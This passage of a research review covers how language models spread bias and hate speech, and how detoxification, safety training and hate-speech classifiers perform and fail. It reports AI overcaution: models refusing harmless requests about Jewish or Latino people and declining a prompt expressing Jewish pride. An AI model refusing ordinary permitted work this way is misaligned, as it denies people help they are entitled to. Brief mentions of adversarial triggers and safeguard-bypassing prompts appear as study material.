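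Fine-grained control can therefore push readers' judgments either way, at least when they know nothing else about a person. However, the description stayed on the screen while participants chose, so some of them may simply have followed it as advice. The researchers didn't test whether participants would judge the next stranger differently once the description was gone.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

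People may also absorb opinions from a tool that helps them write. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either for or against social media.

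The suggestions moved the opinions in the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations towards the assistant's side. They also shifted participants' answers to a survey afterwards, by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. In that survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The two assistants moved people in opposite directions, so the result can't be due merely to having an assistant.

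Laziness doesn't fully explain the shift either. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and the posts of those who spent four to six minutes writing still shifted. Few people noticed the slant. Of those who agreed with the assistant, 10% called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

Jakesch and colleagues had chosen a topic on which few people hold fixed views. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested more divisive ones, including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026). *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people, in which participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased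 AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale.

Scientific American reports that even people who accepted none of the suggested text changed their views. Reading the suggestions may therefore be enough, in which case the result would also be relevant to people who never write with a model. The researchers told some participants before the task that the assistant might be biased and told others afterwards, but "nothing helped", according to Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies.

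Neither study used hateful suggestions. A user might immediately reject an insult to a minority but accept a mild sentence about the strain newcomers put on local schools. The subtler text seems more likely to have an effect, but this is an untested guess.

### Can people and models make each other more biased?

Because models and people learn from each other, a small bias could grow as it passes between them. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this with pictures of faces. Fifty people glanced at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. A classifier trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

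The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. If 53 of every 100 answers are "sad" and nothing in the pictures predicts which ones get that answer, a program will be right most often by always answering "sad". When the researchers trained the classifier on random answers with that slight imbalance, it answered "sad" every time.

Fifty new people then did the task, judging each group before seeing the classifier's answer, so they couldn't simply copy it. Their share of "sad" answers rose from 49.9% to 56.3%, a shift of 0.84 standard deviations, and reached 61.4% in the last round. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no clear change.

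Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second classifier on the more biased answers, so they can't say whether the bias would keep growing or level off over repeated rounds. They also didn't test whether the bias lasted. In a related task, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate, so what people learn depends on the algorithm they work with.

Similar effects appear with social stereotypes, though again the researchers used pictures. When Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed White men. After viewing these pictures, people were more likely to choose a White man when asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager (38.2% of choices, up from 32.4%). Among people who saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%.

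In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied a stereotype that they could check against official figures. Women and men in the American workforce are about the same age, but online pictures show women as younger. The researchers had 459 Americans search Google for pictures of either occupations or unrelated things such as guitars, then estimate the average age of people in various jobs.

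Participants who had found a picture of a woman estimated workers' ages as 5.46 years lower than those who had found a picture of a man. This difference overstates the effect of the pictures, because people already held the stereotype. Participants who had searched for unrelated things guessed that workers were 2.15 years younger in jobs they thought of as mostly female. Seeing pictures of the occupations widened that gap by 0.84 years, which is the better measure of how much the pictures amplified the stereotype.

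### Do readers discount text from a machine?

Readers might take a text less seriously if they know a program wrote it. If so, experiments that hide the source would exaggerate the harm. Glickman and Sharot tested this by sometimes telling participants that a classifier's answers came from a person, or that a person's answers came from a classifier. The table shows how often participants changed their answer when the classifier or person disagreed with them.

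| True source of the answer | Labelled as AI | Labelled as a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| People | 31.8% | 11.3% |

The AI label made people two to three times as likely to yield. The writing experiments are consistent with this, since participants knew they were using an automatic assistant and still changed their views. When Jakesch and colleagues' assistant contradicted people, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise.

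However, people may expect computers to be good at judging faces, and hate speech is different. A threat is frightening partly because somebody nearby may mean it, so a family might be less afraid of an abusive letter if they knew a bot had sent it to thousands of addresses. They might be just as afraid if they thought a neighbour had used a model to write it. None of these experiments showed the same hateful message to its targets with different labels, and in practice readers often have no label to go by.

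### From a biased text to a harmed person

A model's hateful or stereotyped text can harm a group by changing what some readers believe, which can lead some of those readers to treat members of the group worse.

| Step | Best evidence | Does it show cause and effect? |
|---|---|---|
| A control changes the output | The same model with and without a persona | Yes |
| The output reaches people | Public posts by GPT-4chan and Grok | It shows that this happens, but not how many people read the posts |
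| Reading changes beliefs | Experiments with slanted suggestions, stereotyped descriptions and human hate speech | Yes, but mostly over a single session |
| Beliefs change conduct | Surveys and regional crime figures | No |

The evidence is weakest on whether reading hate speech changes how people act. People who see more hate speech report more violent behaviour, but violent people may also seek it out. Madriaza and colleagues found no link between the amount of online hate from an area and its rate of hate crime (−0.02 standard deviations), but this is a crude test because many other things affect crime. Hateful comments are often followed by more hateful comments (0.51), though a news story that angers many people at once would produce the same pattern.

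Good causal evidence of effects on conduct exists only for writing. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, the assistant changed the posts participants wrote, and on a real platform other people would have read them.

An abusive letter can frighten a family as soon as they read it, whatever anyone else believes. The residents' courteous letter about housing, however, harms the family only if a landlord acts on it.

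A stereotype can also affect a decision without changing anyone's mind. Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write 34,560 CVs for applicants with men's and women's names. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average and gave them almost a year less experience. When it scored CVs for quality, it rated older men highest. An employer who used those scores to shortlist applicants could pass over older women without believing or even reading a stereotype about them.

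## Which safeguards inside the model work, and what do they cost?

Safeguards inside a language model can greatly reduce open abuse, and some recent models have refused every simple request for hate speech that researchers tried. The safeguards do less to reduce stereotypes and politely worded hatred, because they mostly detect insults and suspicious words. They also often make a model worse at discussing minority groups or handling minority dialects.

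### Five places to intervene

| Safeguard | When it acts | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before training | Developers remove toxic documents, so the model learns less from them |
| Training against a score | During further training | The model writes text, a program scores it for toxicity, and training penalises high scores |
| Safety training | During further training | The model learns from examples and ratings to refuse harmful requests or redirect them |
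| Control while writing | During each reply | A classifier guides the choice of words or picks the least toxic of several drafts |
| Instructions against bias | In the prompt | A developer tells the model not to rely on stereotypes |

Detoxification is researchers' term for any method that aims to make a model's output less toxic. Most of the careful measurements of its side effects date from 2021 to 2023 and concern models much weaker than today's. Those methods' failures are still informative because newer safeguards fail in similar ways.

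### PPLM's detoxification test

PPLM uses a classifier to guide a model as it generates text. Dathathri and colleagues trained a small toxicity classifier on labelled comments and used it to steer GPT-2 away from toxic text. Some passages began with the name of a group, and others with triggers, strings of near-nonsense that a program had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. Annotators judged 50 passages for each opening, with and without PPLM.

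| Opening | Toxic without PPLM | Toxic with PPLM | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 0.23 |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 (12%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 0.07 |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 (8%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 0.36 |
| Ten triggers | 318 of 500 (63.6%) | 23 of 500 (4.6%) | below 10⁻⁸⁵ |

Toxicity fell with all ten triggers, and the fall is far too large to be chance. None of the three changes for group names is significant at the 5% level. The P values are meant to test for a fall in toxicity, but the one for "Blacks" matches a test for a rise. A test for a fall gives about 0.64.

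Pooling the three names doesn't make the result much clearer. Toxic passages fell from 15 of 150 to 10 of 150, which gives a P value of about 0.15. The researchers would have needed roughly 570 passages per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 10% to 6%. Their test therefore shows that PPLM worked against the triggers, but not whether it helped with ordinary mentions of a group, which are far more common.

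The trigger result may also overstate how well PPLM works. The triggers were specific to unguided GPT-2, so any change to that model's internal values might have stopped them from working. PPLM was also very slow, taking about 25 seconds per completion compared with a tenth of a second for GPT-2 alone, according to Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023) in *CFL*.

### Three methods on one model

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared PPLM with two kinds of filter on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. To filter the training data, the researchers scored every document in C4 for toxicity with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold. The strictest threshold kept 22% of the documents. To filter the output, they had the model write up to four continuations, stopping as soon as a classifier rated one as almost certainly not toxic. If none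 passed, they used the least toxic.

The table gives the share of openings for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

| Method | Harmless openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% |
| PPLM | 25% | 76% |
| Strictest data filter | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| All three | 1% | 8% |

PPLM did better here than in the *DExperts* comparison, where it had almost no effect, but it was still the weakest of the three. The output filter was the most effective single method, although it needs no access to the model's internal values. It can require the model to generate up to four times as much text.

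Human raters agreed that the methods made the text less toxic. After strong detoxification, they judged most of the passages that Perspective API still scored above 0.75 to be false alarms. Among the passages from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further might therefore have removed more mentions of gay people without removing much abuse.

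Welbl and colleagues measured the damage to the model mainly by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token, averaged over a text. A lower loss means better predictions. The strictest data filter raised the loss about as much as shrinking the model to a third of its size. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

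Some of this loss is intended, since a detoxified model should be worse at predicting abuse. The loss rose by 34% on the documents most likely to be toxic and by 7% on the least toxic ones. Raters noticed little change in the quality of the generated text, with scores for grammar, clarity and consistency with the opening all within four percentage points of the original model's.

### Who loses the most?

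Data filtering worsened the model's predictions by more than the average for some groups. Without filtering, the model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering made predictions worse for both, but more so for women. Among the ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Filtering also worsened predictions more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, the researchers' term for language associated with White Americans.

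Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern with GPT-2. They tested an output filter and three methods that change the model's probabilities: further training on harmless comments, PPLM, and GeDi, which combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 62 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 62 equally likely tokens.

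| Tweets | GPT-2 alone | Further training | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, White-aligned English | 70 | 222 | 160 | 202 |
| Harmless, White-aligned English | 62 | 156 | 133 | 95 |
| Harmless, African American English | 193 | 540 | 425 | 328 |
| Harmless, mentioning a minority | 129 | 425 | 555 | 384 |

The last row is the most worrying. With all three methods, perplexity rose by a larger factor for harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim" than for toxic tweets. PPLM suppressed these harmless mentions of minorities more than it suppressed abuse, multiplying perplexity by 4.3 for the harmless tweets and by only 2.3 for the toxic ones.

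The table is weaker evidence of harm to African American English. Perplexity rose by more points for African American English than for harmless White-aligned English, but it also started much higher. Further training multiplied it by 2.8 for African American English and by 2.5 for White-aligned English, and the differences for PPLM and GeDi were just as small. Stronger settings widened the gap. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for White-aligned English without detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at GeDi's strongest tested setting.

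Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare continuations from the detoxified models with GPT-2's, using 50 openings in each dialect. All the methods reduced toxicity, but text quality was consistently lower for African American English. The models tended to change the subject. When judging relevance to the topic, people preferred GeDi's text half as often for African American English openings as for White-aligned ones. This test was small, but it is more direct evidence of quality than perplexity because people judged the text itself.

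A small rise in loss doesn't prove that a safeguard is fair. Welbl and colleagues show this for output filters. If a filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε, and the text has n tokens, the loss per token can rise by at most

−ln(ε) ÷ n

Suppose a biased filter rejects nine out of ten texts about women and accepts everything else. For a text of 100 tokens, ε is 0.1 and the loss rises by at most 0.023 per token. That is about a seventh of the increase the strictest data filter caused on the least toxic documents, even though the biased filter removes most texts about women. Developers therefore need to count what a filter removes as well as measure how well the model predicts.

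### How a group's name becomes a warning sign

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used to train toxicity classifiers. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of minorities often appear in toxic text. If 60 of the 100 training comments that mention Muslims are abusive, a classifier can learn to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of abuse. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English also mislabel harmless examples of it as toxic.

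Causal methods try to separate a word's own contribution from that of the words around it. They replace the word with plausible alternatives and see how far the toxicity score falls. In an example from Madhavan and colleagues, a sentence calling people of one gender stupid scores 0.92. Replacing the gender gives an average of 0.88, so that word contributes only 0.04. Replacing "stupid" gives an average of 0.05, so "stupid" contributes 0.87. Averaging over all the sentences that contain a word w gives its average treatment effect, or ATE:

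ATE(w) = average of [f(s) − f(s′)]

where f is the classifier's score, s is the original sentence and s′ is the sentence with w replaced.

*Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation* compares these effects with the original scores of seven classifiers. The correction lowered the score for "gay" from 0.47 to 0.17 in the simplest classifier and from 1.00 to 0.20 in a small neural network. It didn't help with "Black" in three neural networks, where it raised the score from zero to between 0.06 and 0.10.

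The paper also proves that the effect of a harmless group name can't exceed 0.25, but only under certain assumptions. One is that every toxic sentence containing the name also contains a more toxic word. This is reasonable for insults but fails for the residents' courteous letter about housing, where no word is offensive. If "families of that religion" became "families with dogs", the letter would no longer be hateful. A good classifier's score would fall, and the method would attribute the drop to the religion's name.

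Madhavan and colleagues used the word scores to train GPT-2 and another model, OPT. They had the models continue toxic openings and penalised text containing high-scoring words, alternating this with ordinary training on harmless text to preserve fluency. The chance that OPT wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 23.7% to 12.0% for harmless openings, but stayed at 96.6% for toxic ones. The method doesn't slow the model down, because all the extra work happens during training.

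The trained models also lost less of their ability to predict text about protected groups than Welbl and colleagues' models did. This may be partly because their treatment was weaker than the strictest data filter, which more than halved the figure for toxic openings. Madhavan and colleagues don't claim to have eliminated the bias, because their word scores still come from classifiers that share it.

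Classifiers can pick up other accidental cues. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* gives the example of a forum where abusive posts contain more grammatical errors. A classifier trained there might miss a language model's abusive text because it is grammatical. The paper proposes training on several sources, such as Reddit and newspaper comments, and favouring cues that work in all of them. This could remove a cue peculiar to one forum, but not a bias against the word "gay" that all the sources share.

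### Refusals that miss their target

Today's chatbots rely heavily on safety training. They may refuse a request outright or, as *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) notes, steer the conversation elsewhere. Some developers also train their models on detailed written safety policies.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested how well 21 open-weight models tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Other language models judged the replies. These are five of the results on one of the four test collections, OR-Bench:

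| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with the rate of unsafe answers (−0.03). Airavata refused more harmless requests than any other model in the table and still answered many harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both. The rate of unsafe answers is less certain because the two judging models often disagreed about them. All five models are also small, and stronger ones may do better.

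*DART* (2026), in contrast, describes earlier work on OR-Bench in which models with more intensive safety training refused more harmless requests. Both findings can be true, because making a given model more cautious usually makes it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. A model that understands requests better can refuse fewer harmless requests and also answer fewer harmful ones, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety.

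Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is more common when the requests are about certain groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless *ToxiGen* statements about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people, compared with 8.6% overall. When a prompt expressed pride in being Jewish, Llama-3-8B replied that it couldn't say anything that might seem discriminatory. A school that uses such a model to discuss Jewish history could get similar refusals.

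These extra refusals didn't bring better protection. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.19% of hostile prompts about Jewish people, one of its highest rates, and to 0.04% of those about Muslims. The least protected group seems to depend on the model. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that it is people with disabilities, and their most striking figure is that Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of hostile prompts about mental disability. But Airavata is weak by their other measures, and Llama-3.1-8B's highest rates were for women, Jewish people and Chinese people.

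The form of the training examples contributes to over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the refusal statement in each example from the explanation of what is wrong with the request, and finds that the statement is a significant cause of false refusals. A model trained on the same refusal statement after thousands of requests may learn to link it to words those requests have in common. Examples that explain the problem may better teach the model which requests to refuse.

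Refusal tests also miss models that answer but deny real differences between groups, an error *DART* calls "false equality". For example, a model asked whether women of childbearing age generally need more iron than men might reply that everyone needs the same amount. The answer sounds fair and would pass a toxicity filter, but it is wrong and could affect someone's health.

### Instructions and stated identities

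Telling a model not to stereotype takes almost no effort, but it barely helped in Gupta and colleagues' exam experiment. In Macocco and colleagues' comparison, simple prompts removed less toxicity than activation steering. Better wording or a newer model might make these prompts more effective.

Safeguards can also treat users differently according to what they reveal about themselves. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open-weight models for short completions of 2,219 Wikipedia sentence openings. In some requests, the user said in standard English that he was a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others, he stated no identity but wrote in standard English, African American English or Singaporean English.

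When a user said he was Black, refusals rose and the answers were less like the original Wikipedia text. When he wrote in dialect instead, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers were closer to Wikipedia, but they were also more negative, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training teaches models to react to explicit identity words but not to indirect signals. A Black user might therefore get less help if he states his race, and less careful answers if he only writes in dialect.

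The dialect result should be treated with caution because each dialect appeared in only one artificial sentence. The African American version was also full of slang, and no request used equally slangy standard English, so informality may account for part of the effect. Still, the result fits earlier research cited by Haq and Saldías, in which models produced favourable descriptions of African Americans when a prompt named their race but negative judgements when only dialect implied it.

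None of these experiments tested whether a safeguard narrows the differences between messages tailored to men and to women. A developer could test this by repeating the energy audit with and without an instruction against stereotypes and comparing the differences in each case. The developer would also need to check that the messages remain useful, since a model could remove the differences by not tailoring the messages at all.

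### Antisemitism in Persian and English

Safeguards may also depend on the language a person uses. ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026) compares how GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 answered eight questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran. All four named and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian than in English. When asked whether Donald Trump was a puppet of the Jews, Grok firmly rejected the claim in English and linked it to conspiracy theories. One of its Persian answers said only that he wasn't a puppet "in the strictest sense".

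Some of the difference comes from the language itself. Persian has a common adjective meaning "Jewlike" that people use as an insult, and the models may have often seen it used without objection. When a question used this word about American policy, Gemini usually called it antisemitic in English but gave a political analysis in Persian. Persian training text is also scarcer, and less of it explains and rejects antisemitic ideas.

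Vocabulary can't explain every difference between the English and Persian answers. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in Persian. Some of the models' Persian answers discussed the war as a future possibility when it had already begun. ADL argues that a model with the relevant knowledge in English should be able to use it in Persian. This is a fair standard for facts and conspiracy theories, but what counts as an ordinary insult may differ between languages.

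The gap between the Persian and English answers runs in a consistent direction, but its size is unclear because ADL didn't count how often each model failed. The researchers mostly read the Persian answers in machine translation, which might have softened them, and a native speaker checked a sample of only 20. ADL reports 800 responses, but eight questions asked ten times in two languages on four models would give 640. Persian and English speakers could measure the gap more reliably by rating the original answers in their own languages on the same scale.

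The English answers aren't a perfect standard either. JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* reports that ADL held more than 25,000 chats with six leading models in 2025 and found gaps in all of their responses to antisemitic and extremist content.

### When users control the model

People who run open-weight models can remove the safeguards inside them, so they can't be relied on to stop a determined user of such a model. These safeguards can still hinder misuse of chatbots that a company hosts. They can also prevent harm from careless instructions and innocent requests, because the people who write those have no reason to remove the safeguards.

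The drawbacks of these safeguards fall on the people who keep them, because a harasser who removes them also gets rid of the false refusals. A support group for gay teenagers that uses the model as released may find that it avoids the subject they want to discuss.

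## How well do classifiers recognise generated hate speech?

Classifiers recognise most of the openly hateful text that language models write, but they also flag a lot of harmless text and miss much of the hostility that is politely worded. Hateful posts are rare on platforms, so even a fairly accurate classifier can flag many more harmless posts than hateful ones. Classifiers are therefore better suited to choosing which posts a human moderator should read first than to removing posts automatically.

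### Precision, recall and rarity

A detector gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags the text if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of hateful texts that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that really are hateful. A lower threshold catches more hateful texts but usually flags more harmless ones too, so recall rises while precision tends to fall. F1 combines the two measures:

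F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. A high F1 requires both high precision and high recall, so a detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18.

Suppose a detector catches 85% of hateful posts and flags 15% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 posts from a test set that is half hateful and 100,000 from a platform where 1% are hateful.

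| | Test set | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 42,500 of 50,000 | 850 of 1,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 7,500 of 50,000 | 14,850 of 99,000 |
| Precision | 85% | 5.4% |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but on the platform about 19 of every 20 flagged posts are harmless. For half of the flagged posts to be hateful, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 15% to below 0.9% without the detector catching fewer hateful posts.

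The assumed 1% is realistic. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew random samples from all the tweets posted on September 21, 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each of the 240,000 sampled tweets. The hateful share averaged 0.7%, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

They then tested publicly available detectors using average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Average precision was 87.2% on short sentences written to probe detectors, 40% on datasets from earlier research, and only 9.4% on the random tweets. The score fell partly because hate speech is rare in random tweets. The detectors also confused hate speech with ordinary insults, which were between 2.5 and 19 times as common. About a third of the 50 tweets that the best detector scored highest in each sample were offensive but not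 hateful.

These tweets date from before ChatGPT's release, so they show how rare hate speech was on Twitter, not how well detectors handle generated text.

### HateBench and its replication

Shen and colleagues tested detectors on the 7,838 HateBench texts that weren't refusals. Becker and colleagues repeated the test on the same texts with nine detectors. The table shows the F1 scores they reported for six of the nine, with scores on a separate collection of human-written comments for comparison.

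| Detector | All generated texts | GPT-3.5 texts | GPT-4 texts | Human-written comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.844 | 0.909 | 0.746 | 0.663 |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 0.838 | 0.941 | 0.658 | 0.520 |
| Perspective API | 0.819 | 0.933 | 0.613 | 0.484 |
| LFTW | 0.818 | 0.907 | 0.664 | 0.549 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.811 | 0.913 | 0.608 | 0.593 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.722 | 0.809 | 0.573 | 0.472 |

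TweetHate, an open-source detector trained on tweets, came first in both studies. Its F1 was 0.864 in the original study, and most of the difference from its score in the replication comes from how F1 was calculated. Shen and colleagues averaged the F1 for hateful and harmless texts, while the replication's figures match the F1 for hateful texts alone. The original result is 0.848 when calculated for hateful texts alone.

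#### Is GPT-4's hate speech harder to detect?

The detectors score much lower on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's, which may be partly because a smaller share of the GPT-4 texts is hateful (about 31%, compared with 72%). Flagging every text as hateful would give an F1 of 0.84 on the GPT-3.5 texts and 0.47 on the GPT-4 texts. BERT-HateXplain's F1 on the GPT-3.5 texts is 0.809, lower than flagging everything would give.

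Some of the difference is real. Shen and colleagues report that Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's, and these rates don't depend on how many texts are hateful. One reason is swearing, which appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. A detector that reacts to swear words will flag a text that swears while praising a group.

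Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors become less effective as models improve. They may be right, but the prompts may have caused the swearing. Becker and colleagues observed that models often swore when a request included wording meant to bypass their safeguards, even when the result wasn't hateful. Their tests of newer OpenAI models can't settle the question because those models wrote no hateful text to detect.

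#### Is generated hate speech easier to detect than human hate speech?

All eight detectors that Becker and colleagues ran on the human-written comments scored lower on them than on GPT-4's texts. This doesn't show that generated hate speech is easier to recognise, because the comments came from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, and different people had labelled them. Becker and colleagues also chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1, and a threshold that suits one collection can be wrong for another. In the original study, Perspective did slightly better on human-written comments (0.679) than on GPT-4's texts (0.621).

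A fairer test would match human and generated posts by subject and how hateful they are. The same people would label both without knowing which were generated, and the researchers would set the thresholds beforehand. The existing comparison still shows that one detector's F1 can range from below 0.5 to above 0.9 depending on the text, so a single score is a poor guide to how the detector will perform on other text.

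Both studies also found that deliberately rewording hateful text makes detectors miss much more of it.

### What happens to text about gay people?

In the replication, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, a precision of about 15%. One of the harmless texts said that gay people are awesome and that its author was glad to be gay. Every other detector except BERT-HateXplain had similar trouble with texts about gay people.

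Becker and colleagues suspect that the problem came from their choice of thresholds, because it disappeared when they repeated the analysis with the original study's results. If the word "gay" raises the score of every text that contains it, many friendly texts could score just above a low threshold. The replication generated 486 texts about each group, fewer than the 595 that were flagged, so some or all of the flagged texts may come from the human-written collection, which uses the same group labels.

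The thresholds are probably only part of the cause. Shen and colleagues masked one word at a time in 1,000 generated texts and measured how much each detector's score changed. "Gay" was the most influential word for Perspective, TweetHate and OpenAI's detector. This alone doesn't prove bias, since whether a sentence is hateful may depend on the group it names.

The evidence for Perspective is older and more direct. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Jigsaw, the Google unit that built the tool, found in early tests that it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw published the problem and held a public competition to reduce this kind of bias. The cause resembles the one that distorts detoxification, where classifiers learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse.

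The overall scores don't show this failure. Perspective's F1 is 0.819, yet a forum for gay teenagers that used it would lose nearly six harmless posts for every hateful one. Anyone choosing a detector should check its precision separately for each group it will affect.

### Can detectors follow an argument?

To catch the residents' courteous letter about housing, a detector has to work out what the residents are asking landlords to do. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested this ability. They started with 4,745 hostile posts and had a language model write three progressively subtler versions of each, all pointing to the same hostile conclusion. They ran 12 detectors on the results, including general-purpose language models instructed to act as moderators. Human annotators also judged whether the hostility was apparent in 500 sampled texts from each of the three subtler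 sets.

| Text | Flagged, average of 12 detectors | Flagged by GPT-5-mini | Hostility apparent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hostile post | 76.8% | 91.6% | not tested |
| Polite argument | 43.5% | 70.4% | 85.0% |
| Polite argument, group named indirectly | 32.9% | 49.4% | 76.0% |
| Hints and disclaimers | 21.2% | 49.8% | 64.0% |

The detectors clearly miss a lot of hostility that people can see, but the table exaggerates the fall. Su and colleagues kept an original post only if most of a panel of 11 detectors flagged it, and they tested several of the same detectors, which guaranteed a high score in the first row. People also couldn't find the hostility in about a third of the subtlest texts, so a detector that didn't flag those texts wasn't necessarily wrong.

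The table also includes no harmless texts, so a detector could score 100% by flagging everything. In a separate test that included harmless arguments, GPT-5-mini classified 72.6% of the texts correctly, compared with 95.1% on *HateCheck*, an older collection of simpler sentences. In a similar mix of 500 hostile and harmless arguments, the majority view of three people matched the intended label 85.7% of the time. The best model therefore did worse than people, but by much less than the main table suggests.

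Su and colleagues also gave three small models the unstated step in each argument. One of them, Qwen3-4B, then flagged 92.4% of the subtlest texts, up from 23.0%. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise hostility but can't reconstruct the reasoning that leads to it. That is plausible, but the missing step is often an explicit claim that the group is harmful. Adding it makes the text openly hostile, which would help even a detector that can't reason.

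Detection was weakest for texts about politics and social class, where hostile arguments can resemble ordinary debate. A detector sensitive enough to catch the residents' letter might also flag a sincere complaint about local housing policy. People also disagree about which of these texts are hate speech, so better software can't fully solve the problem.

### Languages with less training data

Most research on detectors uses English. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models as detectors in eight languages used in Southeast Asia, on short sentences that native speakers had checked. OpenAI's o3 did best in every language, with F1 scores from 0.80 in Thai to 0.89 in Indonesian. Pangea, a multilingual model whose original training left out Tagalog, scored only 0.54 in that language. About two-thirds of the test sentences are hateful, a much higher share than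 on a real platform, so even o3 would be much less precise there.

Before any extra training, the models recognised threats and slurs well. They did badly on sentences that quote hateful language to condemn it, and on sentences that negate a hateful claim. A detector with these weaknesses could silence people who reply to abuse. Slang was also difficult, because its meaning depends on local culture.

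Extra training on labelled posts improved some models and worsened others. Sealion, a model built for the region, rose from 0.58 to 0.74 in Tagalog, while Google's Gemma fell from 0.77 to 0.65 in Mandarin. Ng and colleagues suggest that training can make a model worse when the training posts differ too much from the text it has to classify.

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, trained detectors on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, most of them widely used. The detectors cover harmful content in general, including crime and sexual material. On one collection, the best version had an F1 of 0.88 on English text, 0.83 on translated text and 0.85 on sentences that mixed languages. It detected 85% of the toxic texts in an English collection but only 46% of those in a collection of Thai tweets. The collections differ in more than language, but a developer in Thailand would have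 good reason to test the detector before relying on it.

More labelled data may not be enough to improve hate speech detectors. In *HateDay*, detectors did better in European languages than in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, but Tonneau and colleagues found no clear link between a detector's performance and the number of labelled examples available. Performance was closely related to whether earlier datasets covered the kinds of hatred common in each place (a correlation of 0.76). Political hatred, for example, was common in English tweets but rare in English datasets. Dataset coverage is a promising explanation, but it needs more testing because the study compared only 12 languages and countries.

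### Can a language model be the judge?

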